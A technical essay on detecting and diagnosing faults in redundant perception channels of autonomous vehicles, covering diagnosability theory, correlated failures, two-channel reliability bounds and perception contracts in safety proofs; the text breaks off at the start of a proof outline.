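To identify any t faulty units at once, a system needs at least 2t + 1 units. With only 2t, half of them could be faulty, and each half could pass its own members and fail the other half's, giving the same verdicts whichever half was faulty. At least t other units must also test each unit. With fewer, all of a unit's testers could be faulty, and their verdicts would not show whether the unit was faulty too. Five units are enough for t = 2, but each unit in the ring has only one tester. If every unit tests the next two instead, the ten results identify any two faults.

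Hakimi and Amin proved in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems* (1974) that these two conditions are also sufficient if no two units test each other. A comparison between two channels is a mutual test, so perception usually needs their more general theorem, which adds a third condition. For every p from 0 to t − 1, any set of n − 2t + p units must together test more than p units outside the set.

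*Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) applies the theorem to an example of the software that a car uses to locate itself, with 11 modules processing data from GPS, lidar, cameras, a map and motion sensors. The module that estimates motion from images can reject a picture that is too dark, and the map module can reject a GPS position that lies in water. Every module has at least two testers, which would allow t = 2, but the third condition reduces it to 1. The two modules that compute the car's position, one from GPS and one from the map, have only each other and the final fusion module as testers. If the fusion module and one of those two are both faulty, the verdicts may not show which of the two is faulty.

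Repeating the tests over time can raise t. For the three fastest modules, it rose from 1 to 3 when the tests also compared outputs across three successive instants. But the theorem counts a module at three instants as three units, so a module that stays faulty for the whole 0.02-second window accounts for all three faulty units allowed, and two such modules exceed the limit.

### Three kinds of comparison

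The 1966 model assumes that a working unit always tests another correctly, which is a strong assumption for software that compares a camera with a lidar. In 2022, Antonante and colleagues defined three kinds of test that differ in how they behave when the channels they cover are faulty.

| Kind of test | No channel faulty | Some but not all faulty | All faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | pass | fail | fail |
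| Weak-OR | pass | fail | pass or fail |
| Weaker-OR | pass | pass or fail | pass or fail |

An OR test is hard to build from comparisons alone, because channels that make the same error still match. A Weak-OR test may miss an error that all the channels share, but it must catch every fault that only some of them share. A Weaker-OR test only has to avoid false alarms, so it is the easiest to build.

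### When every comparison passes

If Weak-OR tests compare pairs of channels, the pairs link all n channels directly or through others, and every test passes, which channels could be faulty?

If every test passes, either all the channels are working or all of them are faulty. Suppose one were working and another faulty. A path of comparisons connects them, and somewhere along it a working channel would be compared with a faulty one. That test would have to fail. Preparata and colleagues noted the same two possibilities for a ring in which every verdict is a pass.

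A fault limit of n − 1 or less rules out the second possibility, so every channel's error is at most η. With five channels, this conclusion holds for a fault limit as high as four, whereas identifying the faulty channels requires a limit of at most two. Reaching the conclusion also takes only n − 1 comparisons. For the car with two channels and f = 1, one passed test would put both estimates within 0.5 m of the truth.

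That is better than the earlier bound of η + δ for f + 1 agreeing channels, but only because of the assumption about the test. The car's actual comparison isn't a Weak-OR test, because a faulty camera channel with an error of only 0.8 m can still agree with the lidar. A tolerance below 2η would catch more of these errors but could cause false alarms, which none of the three definitions allows.

So the comparison is only a Weaker-OR test. If we know only that the tests are of this kind, then even when every test passes, any subset of the channels could be faulty, including all of them. The η + δ bound still holds because it also uses the fact that the two estimates lie within δ of each other, which is lost when the result is recorded only as a pass.

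### Agreement along a chain

Applying that fact to a network of comparisons takes some care, because agreement within a tolerance isn't transitive. If the first channel agrees with the second and the second with the third, the first and third may still disagree.

If an obstacle is 30 m away and four channels read 30.5, 31.5, 32.5 and 33.5 m, each reading differs from the next by exactly 1 m. Software that compares only neighboring channels, with a tolerance δ of 1 m, passes all three comparisons. The first channel is working, but the last is off by 3.5 m. When every comparison along a chain of n channels passes, the two ends can still differ by up to (n − 1)δ, which is 3 m here.

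A limit of f faulty channels gives a more precise bound, because any f + 1 neighbours on the chain include at least one working channel. Every channel is therefore at most f steps from a working one. Each step adds at most δ, so the error of any channel is at most η + fδ. For f = 1, this is 1.5 m, the same as comparing all six pairs would give. For f = 3, it is 3.5 m, while comparing all six pairs would still give 1.5 m. When each channel reports a single number, comparing only the highest and lowest readings gives the same bound as comparing every pair.

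Checks between successive readings form chains too. If the software lets a channel's offset change by up to 5 cm between readings, a sensor slowly slipping out of alignment can drift 5 m in a hundred readings and pass every check.

### "Nothing is faulty" as the smallest explanation

In the 1980s, artificial intelligence researchers developed another way to interpret such results. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) starts from a logical description of how a system behaves when its components work. If an observation contradicts that description, at least one component must be faulty. A *diagnosis* is a minimal set of components that removes the contradiction if they are assumed to be faulty, meaning that no smaller part of the set would do so.

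Suppose the camera, lidar and radar channels read 30, 30.4 and 47 m. The camera and radar can't both be working, and neither can the lidar and radar. Reiter calls each of these pairs a *conflict set* and proves that the diagnoses are the minimal sets of channels that include at least one member of every conflict set. Here the diagnoses are the radar alone, and the camera together with the lidar. Both are minimal because neither contains the other. Singling out the radar requires either preferring diagnoses with fewer faults or assuming that at most one channel is faulty.

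If all three channels agree, there is no contradiction, and the theory returns a single diagnosis, the empty set. Reiter comments that if we observe nothing wrong, we have no reason to suspect a component. This rule is sensible for repairing circuits, but it only means that "nothing is faulty" is the smallest explanation. Reiter acknowledges that declaring every component faulty also removes any contradiction, and he excludes that diagnosis by the principle of parsimony.

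*Characterizing Diagnoses and Systems* (de Kleer, Mackworth and Reiter, 1990) examines the difference between the smallest explanation and all the possible ones. One program it discusses is GDE, the general diagnostic engine introduced in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987). GDE puts no restriction on what a faulty component may do. Under its assumptions, all eight combinations of working and faulty channels remain possible when three channels agree, as they do with Weaker-OR tests.

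They also describe a stricter scheme, in which a component counts as faulty only if its present output is wrong. Suppose two inverters are connected in a row, and each should turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. If 0 goes in and 0 comes out, either both inverters are right or both are wrong. The minimal diagnosis is that both are right, but the observation fits the other possibility equally well. Weak-OR tests leave the same two possibilities when they all pass.

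Researchers still build on this theory. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) uses Reiter's definition in work that ranges from sensor networks to computer vision. *An Explainable GNN Framework for Component-Level Anomaly Diagnosis* (2026) combines it with a neural network that operates on a graph of how sensors influence one another, then searches for the minimal diagnoses. *A Unified Framework for Runtime Verification and Model-Based Diagnosis in LOLA* (2026) notes that many minimal diagnoses may remain in practice. The usual remedies are to rank them by size or probability, or to collect more observations until only one remains. Ranking by size works badly when one cause can make several channels faulty together.

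### Experiments with Apollo

Antonante and colleagues tried their methods on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in a simulator that supplied the true positions of all obstacles. The simulated car's lidar, radar and front camera each produced a list of detected obstacles, and a fusion module merged these into a fourth list. Each list could contain three kinds of error: a missing or invented obstacle, a position off by more than 2.5 m, or a wrong label such as "car" for "truck". The four modules that produced the lists also had one failure mode each, for a total of 16 failure modes. The monitor ran 18 tests, three for each of the six pairs of lists.

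The monitor checked for missing obstacles by comparing the number of obstacles on two lists within the area both sensors could see, so a camera that missed one pedestrian and reported another that wasn't there would pass. The position test failed if matched obstacles were at least 2.5 m apart, the same distance that defined a position error. Two acceptable estimates would therefore fail if one was 2 m too long and the other 2 m too short. An erroneous estimate that was 3 m too long would pass when compared with one that was 1 m too long. The fused list doesn't provide independent evidence, because the fusion module computes it from the other three lists.

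If the tests behaved as OR tests, the system could always identify up to five active failure modes. The guaranteed number is three for Weak-OR tests and zero for Weaker-OR tests. The model counts a module as failing whenever its list contains an error, so each faulty channel accounts for at least two failure modes, and two faulty channels make at least four. The Weak-OR guarantee therefore covers only one faulty channel at a time.

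Because real tests make mistakes, Antonante and colleagues also used probabilities. They gave each test a chance of detecting each failure mode and a chance of raising a false alarm. Software learned these figures from examples and calculated the most likely set of faults. In the model, each fault has an independent chance of making a test fail. If that chance is 90%, and we ignore false alarms, a test passes 10% of the time with one fault and 1% with two. But when two channels share an error, their lists match, so a test that compares them can be more likely to pass with two faults than with one.

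The simulations covered ten scenarios, including a pedestrian stepping out from behind a truck, an overturned truck and two turkeys on the road, at various times of day and in rain and fog. They produced 1,650 snapshots, with 1,320 used for training and 165 each for testing and validation. The probabilistic method was correct on 93.3% of failure modes, or 93.6% when it also used comparisons over time. The 96.7% and 96.9% given as overall figures in the paper's text are for the lists alone. A much simpler rule, which treated the less trusted sensor as faulty whenever a test failed, was correct on 92.4%.

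The methods ranked differently on detection. Those that reported a fault as soon as any test failed were right 89.1% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the probabilistic method, which sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm. This is a good reason to run a simple detector alongside any more sophisticated method of identification.

In another scenario, kept out of the training and test data, a deer crossed the road. At first the radar detected the deer but the camera did not, so the comparison failed. The monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision, when the car would have needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. Ten repetitions at different times and in different weather produced no false alarms, and the alarm came an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision.

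However, the alarm in the first run stopped as the car came closer and the deer moved out of the radar's field of view and into the lidar's. Only the camera and lidar could now have detected the deer, and both were faulty. They both missed it, so their lists matched, no test failed, and the monitor reported no fault for a few metres. A car that acted on the first alarm would have been safe, but one that treated the later passes as an all-clear would have sped up again towards the deer.

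### What average accuracy leaves out

Most failure modes are inactive most of the time, so an accuracy of 93% is less informative than recall, the share of actual faults that the monitor finds. If one in ten failure modes is active, a monitor that never reports a fault is still 90% accurate. The probabilistic method had a recall of 67%, so it missed about a third of the faults. Its precision was 85%, so about one in seven of the faults it reported wasn't real.

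Antonante and colleagues also derived a bound on the average number of mistakes in future use. With N failure modes and m independent samples, and with probability at least 1 − α,

expected mistakes ≤ average mistakes in the sample + N √(ln(2/α) / 2m).

For most of the methods, the bound was below one mistake per snapshot, with modules and lists counted separately. With 16 failure modes, 1,320 samples and 95% confidence, the square-root term alone is 0.6 mistakes. Reducing it to 0.001 would take about 470 million samples.

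The formula is correct, but it also requires samples that are independent and come from the same conditions as future driving, and it isn't clear that these data meet those requirements. At one every 0.3 seconds, 1,650 snapshots cover about eight minutes, and neighbouring snapshots show nearly the same scene. The scenarios were also designed to be difficult, so they don't represent ordinary driving.

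A safety proof requires the probability that the output's error exceeds ε when every test passes, which even a valid bound on average accuracy doesn't give. Suppose the camera and lidar both miss an obstacle in one snapshot in a thousand, and the monitor gets each of those snapshots completely wrong. Average accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, but at this sampling rate such a snapshot would occur about every five minutes. The average also gives a missed pedestrian the same weight as a van labelled as a car. Estimating the risk that remains when every test passes requires measured rates of joint failure, which a monitor's accuracy figures don't include.

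*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* recommends dedicated fault diagnosis for cases where several sensors degrade together, but diagnosis that relies on comparing those sensors is weakest in these cases. In *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025) try to avoid redundant sensors, which they consider costly. Their software predicts how a set of reliability checks, such as the number of recognisable points in a camera image, would come out under each possible fault. It then chooses a movement that makes those predictions differ as much as possible, and compares them with what the camera records. They demonstrated the method with a space robot that turns to determine whether the cause is a damaged sensor, a changing scene or poor visibility. The movement provides new evidence, so the diagnosis does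 not depend on comparing the same outputs again. But the method assumes that only one fault occurs at a time, so if two occur together, none of its hypotheses is correct.

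## How statistical independence changes what agreement shows

In the car with one camera channel and one lidar channel, a large error can pass the check only if both channels are faulty on the same input. As the fog example showed, the two channels' separate fault rates don't determine how often that happens. The strength of agreement as evidence of accuracy therefore depends on how the channels' faults are related.

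### Coincidence and common cause

Suppose each channel is faulty with probability p for reasons of its own, and that two wrong outputs match with probability s. Suppose also that a common cause, such as fog or a shared calibration mistake, gives both channels matching errors with probability θ. An error can then get past the comparison in two ways. Either the common cause occurs, or it doesn't and both channels go wrong separately and happen to match. Adding the two gives

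P(undetected error) = θ + (1 − θ)sp² ≈ θ + sp².

The value of s depends on how widely the errors vary. If a faulty channel's error is equally likely to be anything between 0.5 m and 10 m, too long or too short, two such errors fall within the car's 1 m tolerance about one time in ten, so s = 0.1. With p = 0.001, independent errors then go undetected on one input in ten million. If θ is 0.00001, a plausible figure chosen for illustration, the common cause produces an undetected error on one input in 100,000, a hundred times as often.

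Comparing the channels is still useful. About one camera reading in a thousand is wrong, but only about one in 100,000 of those that pass the check. The usual further improvements achieve almost nothing, though. Making each channel ten times as reliable makes coincidences a hundred times rarer but lowers the total error rate by only about 1%. Tightening the tolerance, which lowers s, has equally little effect.

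A third channel hardly helps either if the common cause affects it too. Requiring all three to match reduces the coincidence term to around 10⁻¹¹, which again removes about 1% of the total. Accepting any two matching channels out of three is slightly worse than having only two channels, because three pairs can now match by accident. A third channel does help if the common cause doesn't affect it, as when a radar is added to two cameras that low sun can blind.

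*Reliable Remote Inference from Unreliable Components* (Liu, Ma and Tafazolli, 2026) derives a similar formula for computers whose memory develops faults, for example from radiation in orbit. A program stores two copies of some data, reads them back, and accepts the data if the copies match. It accepts wrong data only if both copies contain the same error. If P(e) is the probability of a particular pattern e of flipped bits, and the copies fail independently, the probability of an undetected error is the sum of P(e)² over every pattern with at least one flipped bit. This sum again equals sp², where p is the probability that a copy contains any error and s is the probability that two corrupted copies contain the same one. If each fault flips one of 64 bits at random, s is 1/64.

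Liu and colleagues then let the copies share a single fate with probability c, so that whatever happens to one happens to the other:

P(undetected error) = cp + (1 − c)sp².

They write θ for c, but this θ is different from the one used above. Copies that share a fate are usually both correct, so c must be multiplied by p to give the probability of a shared error. The car's θ of 0.00001 corresponds to c = 0.01.

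They recommend keeping the copies in separate parts of the hardware to reduce c. They also analyse a checksum, a short code that the program computes from the data and keeps in protected memory. With h bits of checksum, the probability of missing a random error is at most 2⁻ʰ, so designers can make undetected errors as rare as they like by adding bits. Perception has no equivalent, because the program computes the checksum while the data is still correct, and the car never has the correct distance.

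### Correlated faults

Designers who can't list every common cause can describe the dependence between two channels with a single number, the correlation ρ of their faults. It is 0 if the faults are independent and 1 if the channels are always faulty together. For two channels with the same fault rate p, the definition is

ρ = (P(both faulty) − p²) / (p(1 − p)),

and rearranging it gives

P(both faulty) = p² + ρp(1 − p) ≈ ρp + p².

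This counts every joint fault, whether or not the outputs match, so it is an upper limit on the probability of an undetected large error. In Liu and colleagues' model, c is this correlation.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) use the formula in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* to show how much a small correlation reduces the benefit of redundancy. With p = 0.001 and ρ = 0.01, both channels are faulty on about 11 inputs in a million, instead of one. At that correlation, a pair of channels is at most about a hundred times as reliable as one channel, however reliable each channel is. If p were one in a million, independent channels would give a millionfold gain, but channels with this correlation would still give only a hundredfold one. To get most of the benefit of independence, ρ has to be about as small as p. Gottschalk and colleagues remark that correlations as low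 as 0.01 are rare in nature. They measured much higher ones between neural networks, and they calculate that proving a correlation is small enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

The second channel can add nothing even when the correlation between the channels' faults looks small. Suppose the camera channel is faulty on 1% of inputs and the lidar channel on 0.01%, and that the camera is faulty every time the lidar is. Then the joint fault rate is 0.01%, the same as the lidar's own rate. But the correlation is only about 0.1, because most camera faults occur while the lidar is working.

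For three channels, Gottschalk and colleagues use a second correlation, ρ′, between the event that the first two are both faulty and the event that the third is. The probability that all three are faulty is roughly ρ′√ρ p. If both correlations are 0.01, three channels are about a thousand times as reliable as one and ten times as reliable as two. The earlier result that a third channel hardly helps relies on different assumptions. If the third channel is always faulty when the first two are, for example because of a common cause that affects all three, ρ′ is about 0.1 and the tenfold gain disappears. The correlation between each pair of channels can be 0.01 in both cases, so measuring the pairs doesn't show whether a third channel helps.

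### Why separate development doesn't produce independence

Suppose two teams build their channels without ever speaking to each other. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that their products will usually still fail together more often than independence predicts. They imagined a large population of programmers who could write a program to the same specification. For each input x, let d(x) be the proportion of the population whose program gets x wrong, which measures how difficult x is. If two programs come from the population at random, both fail on x with probability d(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

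P(both fail) = E[d²] = p² + Var(d),

where p is the average of d, and so the failure rate of a typical program, and Var(d) is the variance of the difficulty. A variance can't be negative, so the programs fail together at least as often as independent ones would. The two figures are equal only if every input is equally difficult, ignoring inputs that never come up.

Suppose 1% of scenes are hard, and the camera and lidar channels each have a 10% chance of failing on a hard scene and never fail on the rest. Each channel's overall failure rate is 0.001, so independence would give a joint rate of 0.000001. The true rate is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, a hundred times higher, even though neither channel influences the other. If the camera channel has failed, the scene must be hard, and on hard scenes the lidar channel fails 10% of the time, not 0.1%. The correlation between their failures is about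 0.1. Adding a third channel with the same weaknesses reduces the joint rate tenfold, to 0.00001, whereas a third channel that failed independently at the same overall rate would reduce it a thousandfold.

Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe how programs fail together, since that tendency probably varies from input to input. For example, on an input that 60% of programs get wrong, a randomly chosen program has a 60% chance of failing, while a majority vote of three has about a 65% chance, and adding more voters makes it worse. On an input that 10% get wrong, the same vote reduces the chance of failure to about 3%. Whether voting helps overall depends on how often the system meets each kind of input.

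Eckhardt and Lee count every joint failure, even when the programs give different wrong answers, because they assume that no backup could take over. A car that can slow down safely when its channels disagree does better than their formula predicts. The formula is also an average over programs that might have been written, whereas two finished neural networks each fail on a definite set of scenes. In the example, each network typically fails on a tenth of the hard scenes. The two sets of failures might coincide, for a joint failure rate of 0.001, or not overlap at all, for a rate of zero. The average of 0.0001 is a reasonable expectation before anyone has tested the pair, but it doesn't guarantee the rate for the pair in the car.

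Experiments tend to find the excess of shared failures that the model predicts. For example, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports 429 inputs on which two or more AI-written programs failed, when independence predicted about 115.

### Deliberately different channels

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the same inputs are hard for everybody. This is plausible for programmers who all learned from similar textbooks, and less so for a camera and a radar. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let each version come from a different development method, with its own difficulty function. The result is

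P(both fail) = p_A p_B + Cov(d_A, d_B),

where the covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for it. A negative covariance makes the pair better than independent. If low sun is hard for the camera and heavy spray is hard for the lidar, and the two conditions never occur together, the channels never fail together at all.

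Mixing methods gives some protection even without a negative covariance. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* considers a negative covariance unlikely, and describes Eckhardt and Lee's result as the worst case without one. This follows from a standard inequality, which implies that a mixed pair fails together, on average, no more often than two versions built by whichever of the two methods produces more joint failures.

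Littlewood and Miller's argument is correct, but when faults are already rare, there is very little benefit in a joint failure rate below the one independence predicts. Suppose low sun and heavy spray each affect 1% of scenes and each gives the relevant channel a 10% chance of failing. Independence would put the joint failure rate at one in a million, so a negative covariance could lower it by at most that amount. A positive covariance could raise it by much more. If a tenth of the low-sun scenes also have heavy spray, as seems likely on a wet evening road, the joint rate is one in 100,000. The rate falls below one in a million only if less than 1% of low-sun scenes have heavy spray, which is less than chance alone would produce. The realistic benefit of different sensors is that they reduce a positive covariance, which is still a good reason to use them.

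### When more agreement lowers confidence

Extra agreement can also be a bad sign. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, calculate the effect of a small chance that a hidden bias affects every observation.

Their main example is the police line-up. An experiment with staged crimes found that 52% of witnesses picked out the culprit when present. When the culprit was absent, 80% of witnesses picked somebody, and if they chose at random among six people, an innocent suspect would be picked about 13% of the time. Gunn and colleagues add a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, for instance because only the suspect fits the description, in which case every witness has a 90% chance of choosing the suspect whether guilty or not. They start from even odds of guilt. If n witnesses all choose the suspect, Bayes' rule gives

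P(guilty) = (0.99 × 0.52ⁿ + 0.01 × 0.9ⁿ) / (0.99 × 0.52ⁿ + 0.99 × 0.13ⁿ + 0.02 × 0.9ⁿ).

The table shows the results for different chances of bias, using the unrounded 13.3%.

| Unanimous witnesses | No bias possible | Bias in 1 line-up in 10,000 | Bias in 1 line-up in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.6% | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 88.0% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 97.7% | 58.5% |
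| 13 | over 99.99% | 90.0% | 51.9% |

If a line-up has a 1% chance of being biased, confidence in the suspect's guilt peaks at three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. Thirteen unanimous witnesses are barely better than no evidence. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are less convincing than three. This happens because honest witnesses often fail to recognise the culprit, so a long unanimous run is improbable in a fair line-up and quite likely in a biased one. Gunn and colleagues connect this with an ancient Jewish rule that required a court to acquit a defendant if all 23 judges voted to condemn him.

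The exact figures are only a rough guide. The witness rates come from an experiment, but Gunn and colleagues chose the 1% and the 90% themselves, and they allow only two possibilities, a fair line-up or a badly biased one. They say that if the model included a range of milder biases, the result would depend heavily on how common each degree of bias was. If the biased observations still carry some information, confidence falls at first and then rises again as evidence accumulates.

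In a car with the channels described above, confidence mostly levels off as more channels agree, instead of falling. A working channel is right 99.9% of the time, so unanimous agreement is normal when everything works and is hardly any evidence of a common cause. Gunn and colleagues' third example behaves the same way. A standard test for prime numbers wrongly accepts a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so k repetitions should reduce the error to at most 4⁻ᵏ. But they estimate a probability of about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ that, within a month, a memory fault alters the program so that it accepts everything. This probability corresponds to θ in θ + sp². After about 21 repetitions, the fault is a more likely source of error than the test itself, and further repetitions barely reduce the total error.

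When a car's perception channels agree more closely than working channels normally would, confidence in their reading can fall. Suppose the errors of working channels are spread evenly over ±0.5 m, and that with probability 0.00001 a software fault makes every channel repeat the same stored reading. If three channels match to within a centimetre, they are probably working, because working channels match that closely about three times in 10,000. If five do, the odds are about 200 to 1 that they are repeating one reading, because five working channels would match that closely only about once in 20 million inputs. The shared reading may still be correct, but it is no stronger evidence than a reading from one channel. Gunn and colleagues suggest that a decision rule with a threshold for sufficient evidence should also have an upper threshold, beyond which the evidence is suspiciously consistent.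 A perception system with both thresholds would raise an alarm when channels differ too little as well as when they differ too much.

### A second channel that may be perfect

All of these formulas require a measure of how two fallible channels fail together, which is hard to obtain. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) avoid this problem by using a different kind of second channel.

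The idea came from the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it is free of faults, so the requirement was only that it fail on no more than one demand in a thousand. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that an engineer might reasonably claim that its design has no faults, and assign a probability to that claim.

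A comparable car would brake if either of two channels reported an obstacle, so the dangerous agreement is two reports of a clear road. Let p_A be the probability that channel A misses an obstacle, and p_B the probability that channel B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one obstacle it would miss. The car fails to brake only if both channels miss the obstacle. A perfect B never misses one, so

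P(both miss) ≤ P(A misses and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B.

Eckhardt and Lee's result doesn't rule out this multiplication, because the second factor is the probability that B is imperfect. Whether B is imperfect is a permanent fact about its design, so it doesn't vary with the difficulty of the scene. If p_A and p_B are known, learning that A has just missed a cyclist doesn't change the probability that B's design has a flaw. Littlewood and Rushby also assume the worst case, in which an imperfect B misses everything A misses. The bound therefore holds however strongly the two channels' failures are correlated.

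In practice nobody knows p_A and p_B, and an assessor's beliefs about them can be linked. If A fails in testing, the assessor may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the requirements for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby account for this by assigning a probability C to flaws that would defeat both channels. This gives a bound of about C + P_A × P_B, where P_A and P_B are the assessor's own estimates. They suggest that a well-designed system could support C = 10⁻⁵, P_A = 10⁻³ and P_B = 10⁻², for a total of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ would reduce the product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would only fall to about 10⁻⁵ because the common-cause term C would remain.

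They also mention a rule, "multiply the claims and add the doubts", that doesn't require independent beliefs. An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues continue this work in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, where the second channel is only "quasi-perfect".

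The second channel also has to avoid false alarms. A channel that always reported an obstacle would count as perfect by this definition, but it would keep the car from ever moving. Littlewood and Rushby therefore calculate separately how often unnecessary interventions occur and how much loss they cause.

### Could a neural network be the possibly perfect channel?

A neural network that recognises obstacles in camera images almost certainly can't be claimed to be perfect, because a network with a known error rate is imperfect by definition. The probability that the second channel is imperfect, p_B, is then 1, and the bound is just p_A, as though the second channel weren't there. This holds even if the network is right 99.99% of the time, because being nearly perfect doesn't lower p_B. Littlewood and Rushby are strict about this even for ordinary software. If the final tests reveal a single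 failure, the channel can no longer be claimed to be perfect, and the engineers have to replace it.

A network that has passed every test so far may have no faults, but a network with a very low error rate would often pass every test too. To conclude that there are no faults, an assessor needs other evidence, such as a design simple enough to check completely or a formal proof that the network meets its specification. A large network is too complex to check completely, and a proof would need a precise description of every image that shows an obstacle, which nobody has. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) allows machine learning in a monitor's sensor but not in its guards, the parts that decide whether the system is leaving its safe region, because learning could make their behaviour unverifiable.

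Keeping learning out of the guard makes its code easier to trust, but the channel also includes the sensor. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) gives the exact condition under which a guard that relies only on observations is sound. Every state of the world that could have produced an observation the guard accepts must be acceptable. A matt black object can reflect too little laser light for a lidar to detect, so the data look like those from an empty road. A guard that accepts such data is unsound, however well its code is verified, and one that rejects them will stop the car on empty roads.

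Littlewood and Rushby describe a monitor that checked the wrong thing on American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997. It treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, but the aeroplane had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor worked as specified and triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitored property matches the event it stands for better on some occasions than on others, so the match has a failure rate, like any other fallible component, and should not be judged by whether it is perfect.

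Their argument can still cover part of a perception system. Suppose channel A is a camera network, and channel B is a short, verified program that brakes whenever the lidar records anything solid in the car's path. B can miss an obstacle because its code is flawed or because the lidar doesn't record the obstacle. Therefore

P(both miss) ≤ p_A × p_B + P(A misses and the lidar records nothing).

The network is well suited to the role of A, which needs only a measured failure rate. Littlewood and Rushby think testing can establish rates down to about 10⁻⁴ if the test cases occur with the same frequencies as in real use. With p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻², the first term is 10⁻⁵, and better verification of B's code can reduce it. The second term is the probability that the network and the lidar both miss an obstacle, so ρp + p² applies to it. If the lidar also misses one obstacle in a thousand, and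 the correlation between its misses and the network's is 0.01, that term is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and work on B's code cannot reduce it.

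## Using agreement to support a perception assumption in a safety proof

Writing out the car's 1 m error assumption and the proof in full makes it clearer how far agreement between the channels can support that assumption. Perception contracts, developed by Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois, are a convenient way to write the assumption.

### Perception contracts

Such a contract is a rule M that gives the set M(x) of allowed outputs for each true state x. For the car, M(x) could be every distance from x − 1 m to x + 1 m. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, set two conditions:

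- *Conformance*: in every state and environment that the contract covers, the real output of perception is in M(x).
- *Correctness*: the whole system stays safe if perception returns any output in M(x), including the worst one every time.

The environment here means conditions such as lighting and fog. Miao and colleagues express correctness using a set R of safe states that the car must never leave. Correctness requires f(x, g(y)) to be in R for every state x in R and every perception output y in M(x), where g is the controller and f gives the next state. Safety follows by induction. The car starts in R, conformance ensures that the first output is in M(x), correctness ensures that the next state is in R, and the same argument applies to every later step.

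Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. Every network conforms to a contract that allows any output, but no useful controller is safe under that contract. If the contract allows only the exact distance, the controller is easy to prove safe, but no camera conforms to the contract.

The two conditions correspond to the two premises of the assume-guarantee rule, and conformance is the difficult one. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, an early paper on the approach, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that it replaces the difficulty of verifying the network directly with the difficulty of showing that M covers what the network does. They didn't try to prove this coverage. They fitted the centre of each set of allowed outputs to the network's behaviour in simulation, made the set as large as safety permitted, and counted how many outputs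 fell inside. For a lane-keeping car and a robot that drives between rows of corn, the figure was over 90% in some conditions and much lower in others.

Li and colleagues applied contracts to an aircraft that lands by camera. Their algorithm starts with a wide range of lighting conditions and discards the difficult ones until it can prove that the aircraft stays inside its approach corridor. It discarded some conditions with normal background light, which surprised them until they found that sun glare was hiding the runway markings. The method worked well at identifying where the camera was reliable in simulation, where the aircraft stayed in the corridor in all 30 landings under the remaining conditions and left it in 8 of 10 under the discarded ones.

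It didn't establish conformance, though. Over 40,000 samples, 92.4% of outputs met the contract, against a target of 90%. In the 30 safe landings, roughly 410 of about 30,000 outputs broke the contract, or about 14 per landing. Presumably the controller recovered because most of these errors were small or brief. But the proof doesn't apply to a landing with even one violation, so it can't explain why those landings were safe. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, report that the contracts they built from data also generalised well to new images, which is the same kind of evidence.

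A car on the road can't look up M(x) because its true state x is unknown, so Miao and colleagues use the contract in reverse. Given an output y, their software lists the states that could have produced it, and the controller acts on the most dangerous one. With the car's contract, a reading of 37 m could come from any distance between 36 and 38 m, so the controller would assume 36 m. If perception satisfies the contract, the true state is on the list, and an action that is safe in the most dangerous state is also safe in the true one. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2024), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, also learn such lists from data, but claim only that the list contains the true value with high probability.

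Miao and colleagues tested the idea on adaptive cruise control in a simulator, with 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. With perfect perception, all 54 runs were safe. With camera networks, 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, and the corrected runs took only 2.8% longer on average than runs with perfect perception. In the logs of the other 12, they found that the true state was sometimes missing from the list. These failures don't contradict the theorem, because it assumes conformance, which failed in those runs. The software had learned the lists from about 5,000 examples, and on test data 91.2% of the lists contained the true state.

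### A proof with a monitor

Comparing channels could help with conformance. A car with a monitor receives either a distance or an alarm, so its contract becomes

M(x) = [x − ε, x + ε] ∪ {alarm}.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend interfaces of this kind, in which perception reports explicitly that its output is unknown or degraded. The monitored system conforms if it never returns a distance that is wrong by more than ε. The proof then has three steps:

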